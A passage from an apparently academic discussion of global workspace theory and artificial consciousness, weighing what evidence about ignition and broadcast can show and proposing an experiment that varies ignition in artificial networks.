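In people, ignition, broadcast and report tend to occur together, so the same recordings support both the claim that broadcast makes information accessible and the claim that ignition does. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, makes a similar point about the workspace as a whole: evidence from organisms cannot show whether a workspace is sufficient for consciousness in general or only in a living body. McClelland concludes that nobody can justify a verdict on artificial consciousness, even for a machine that has every listed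 indicator of consciousness.

The narrower question of what ignition contributes to access is easier to answer, because an engineer can vary ignition without changing the rest of the system. The comparison suggested for the networks of Ennis and colleagues, in which one copy stays inside the stability bound and the other may exceed it, could be run on the jobs that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list. The two copies should differ most when rivals are nearly tied, when inputs are noisy, and when the system has to keep using an input that is no longer present.
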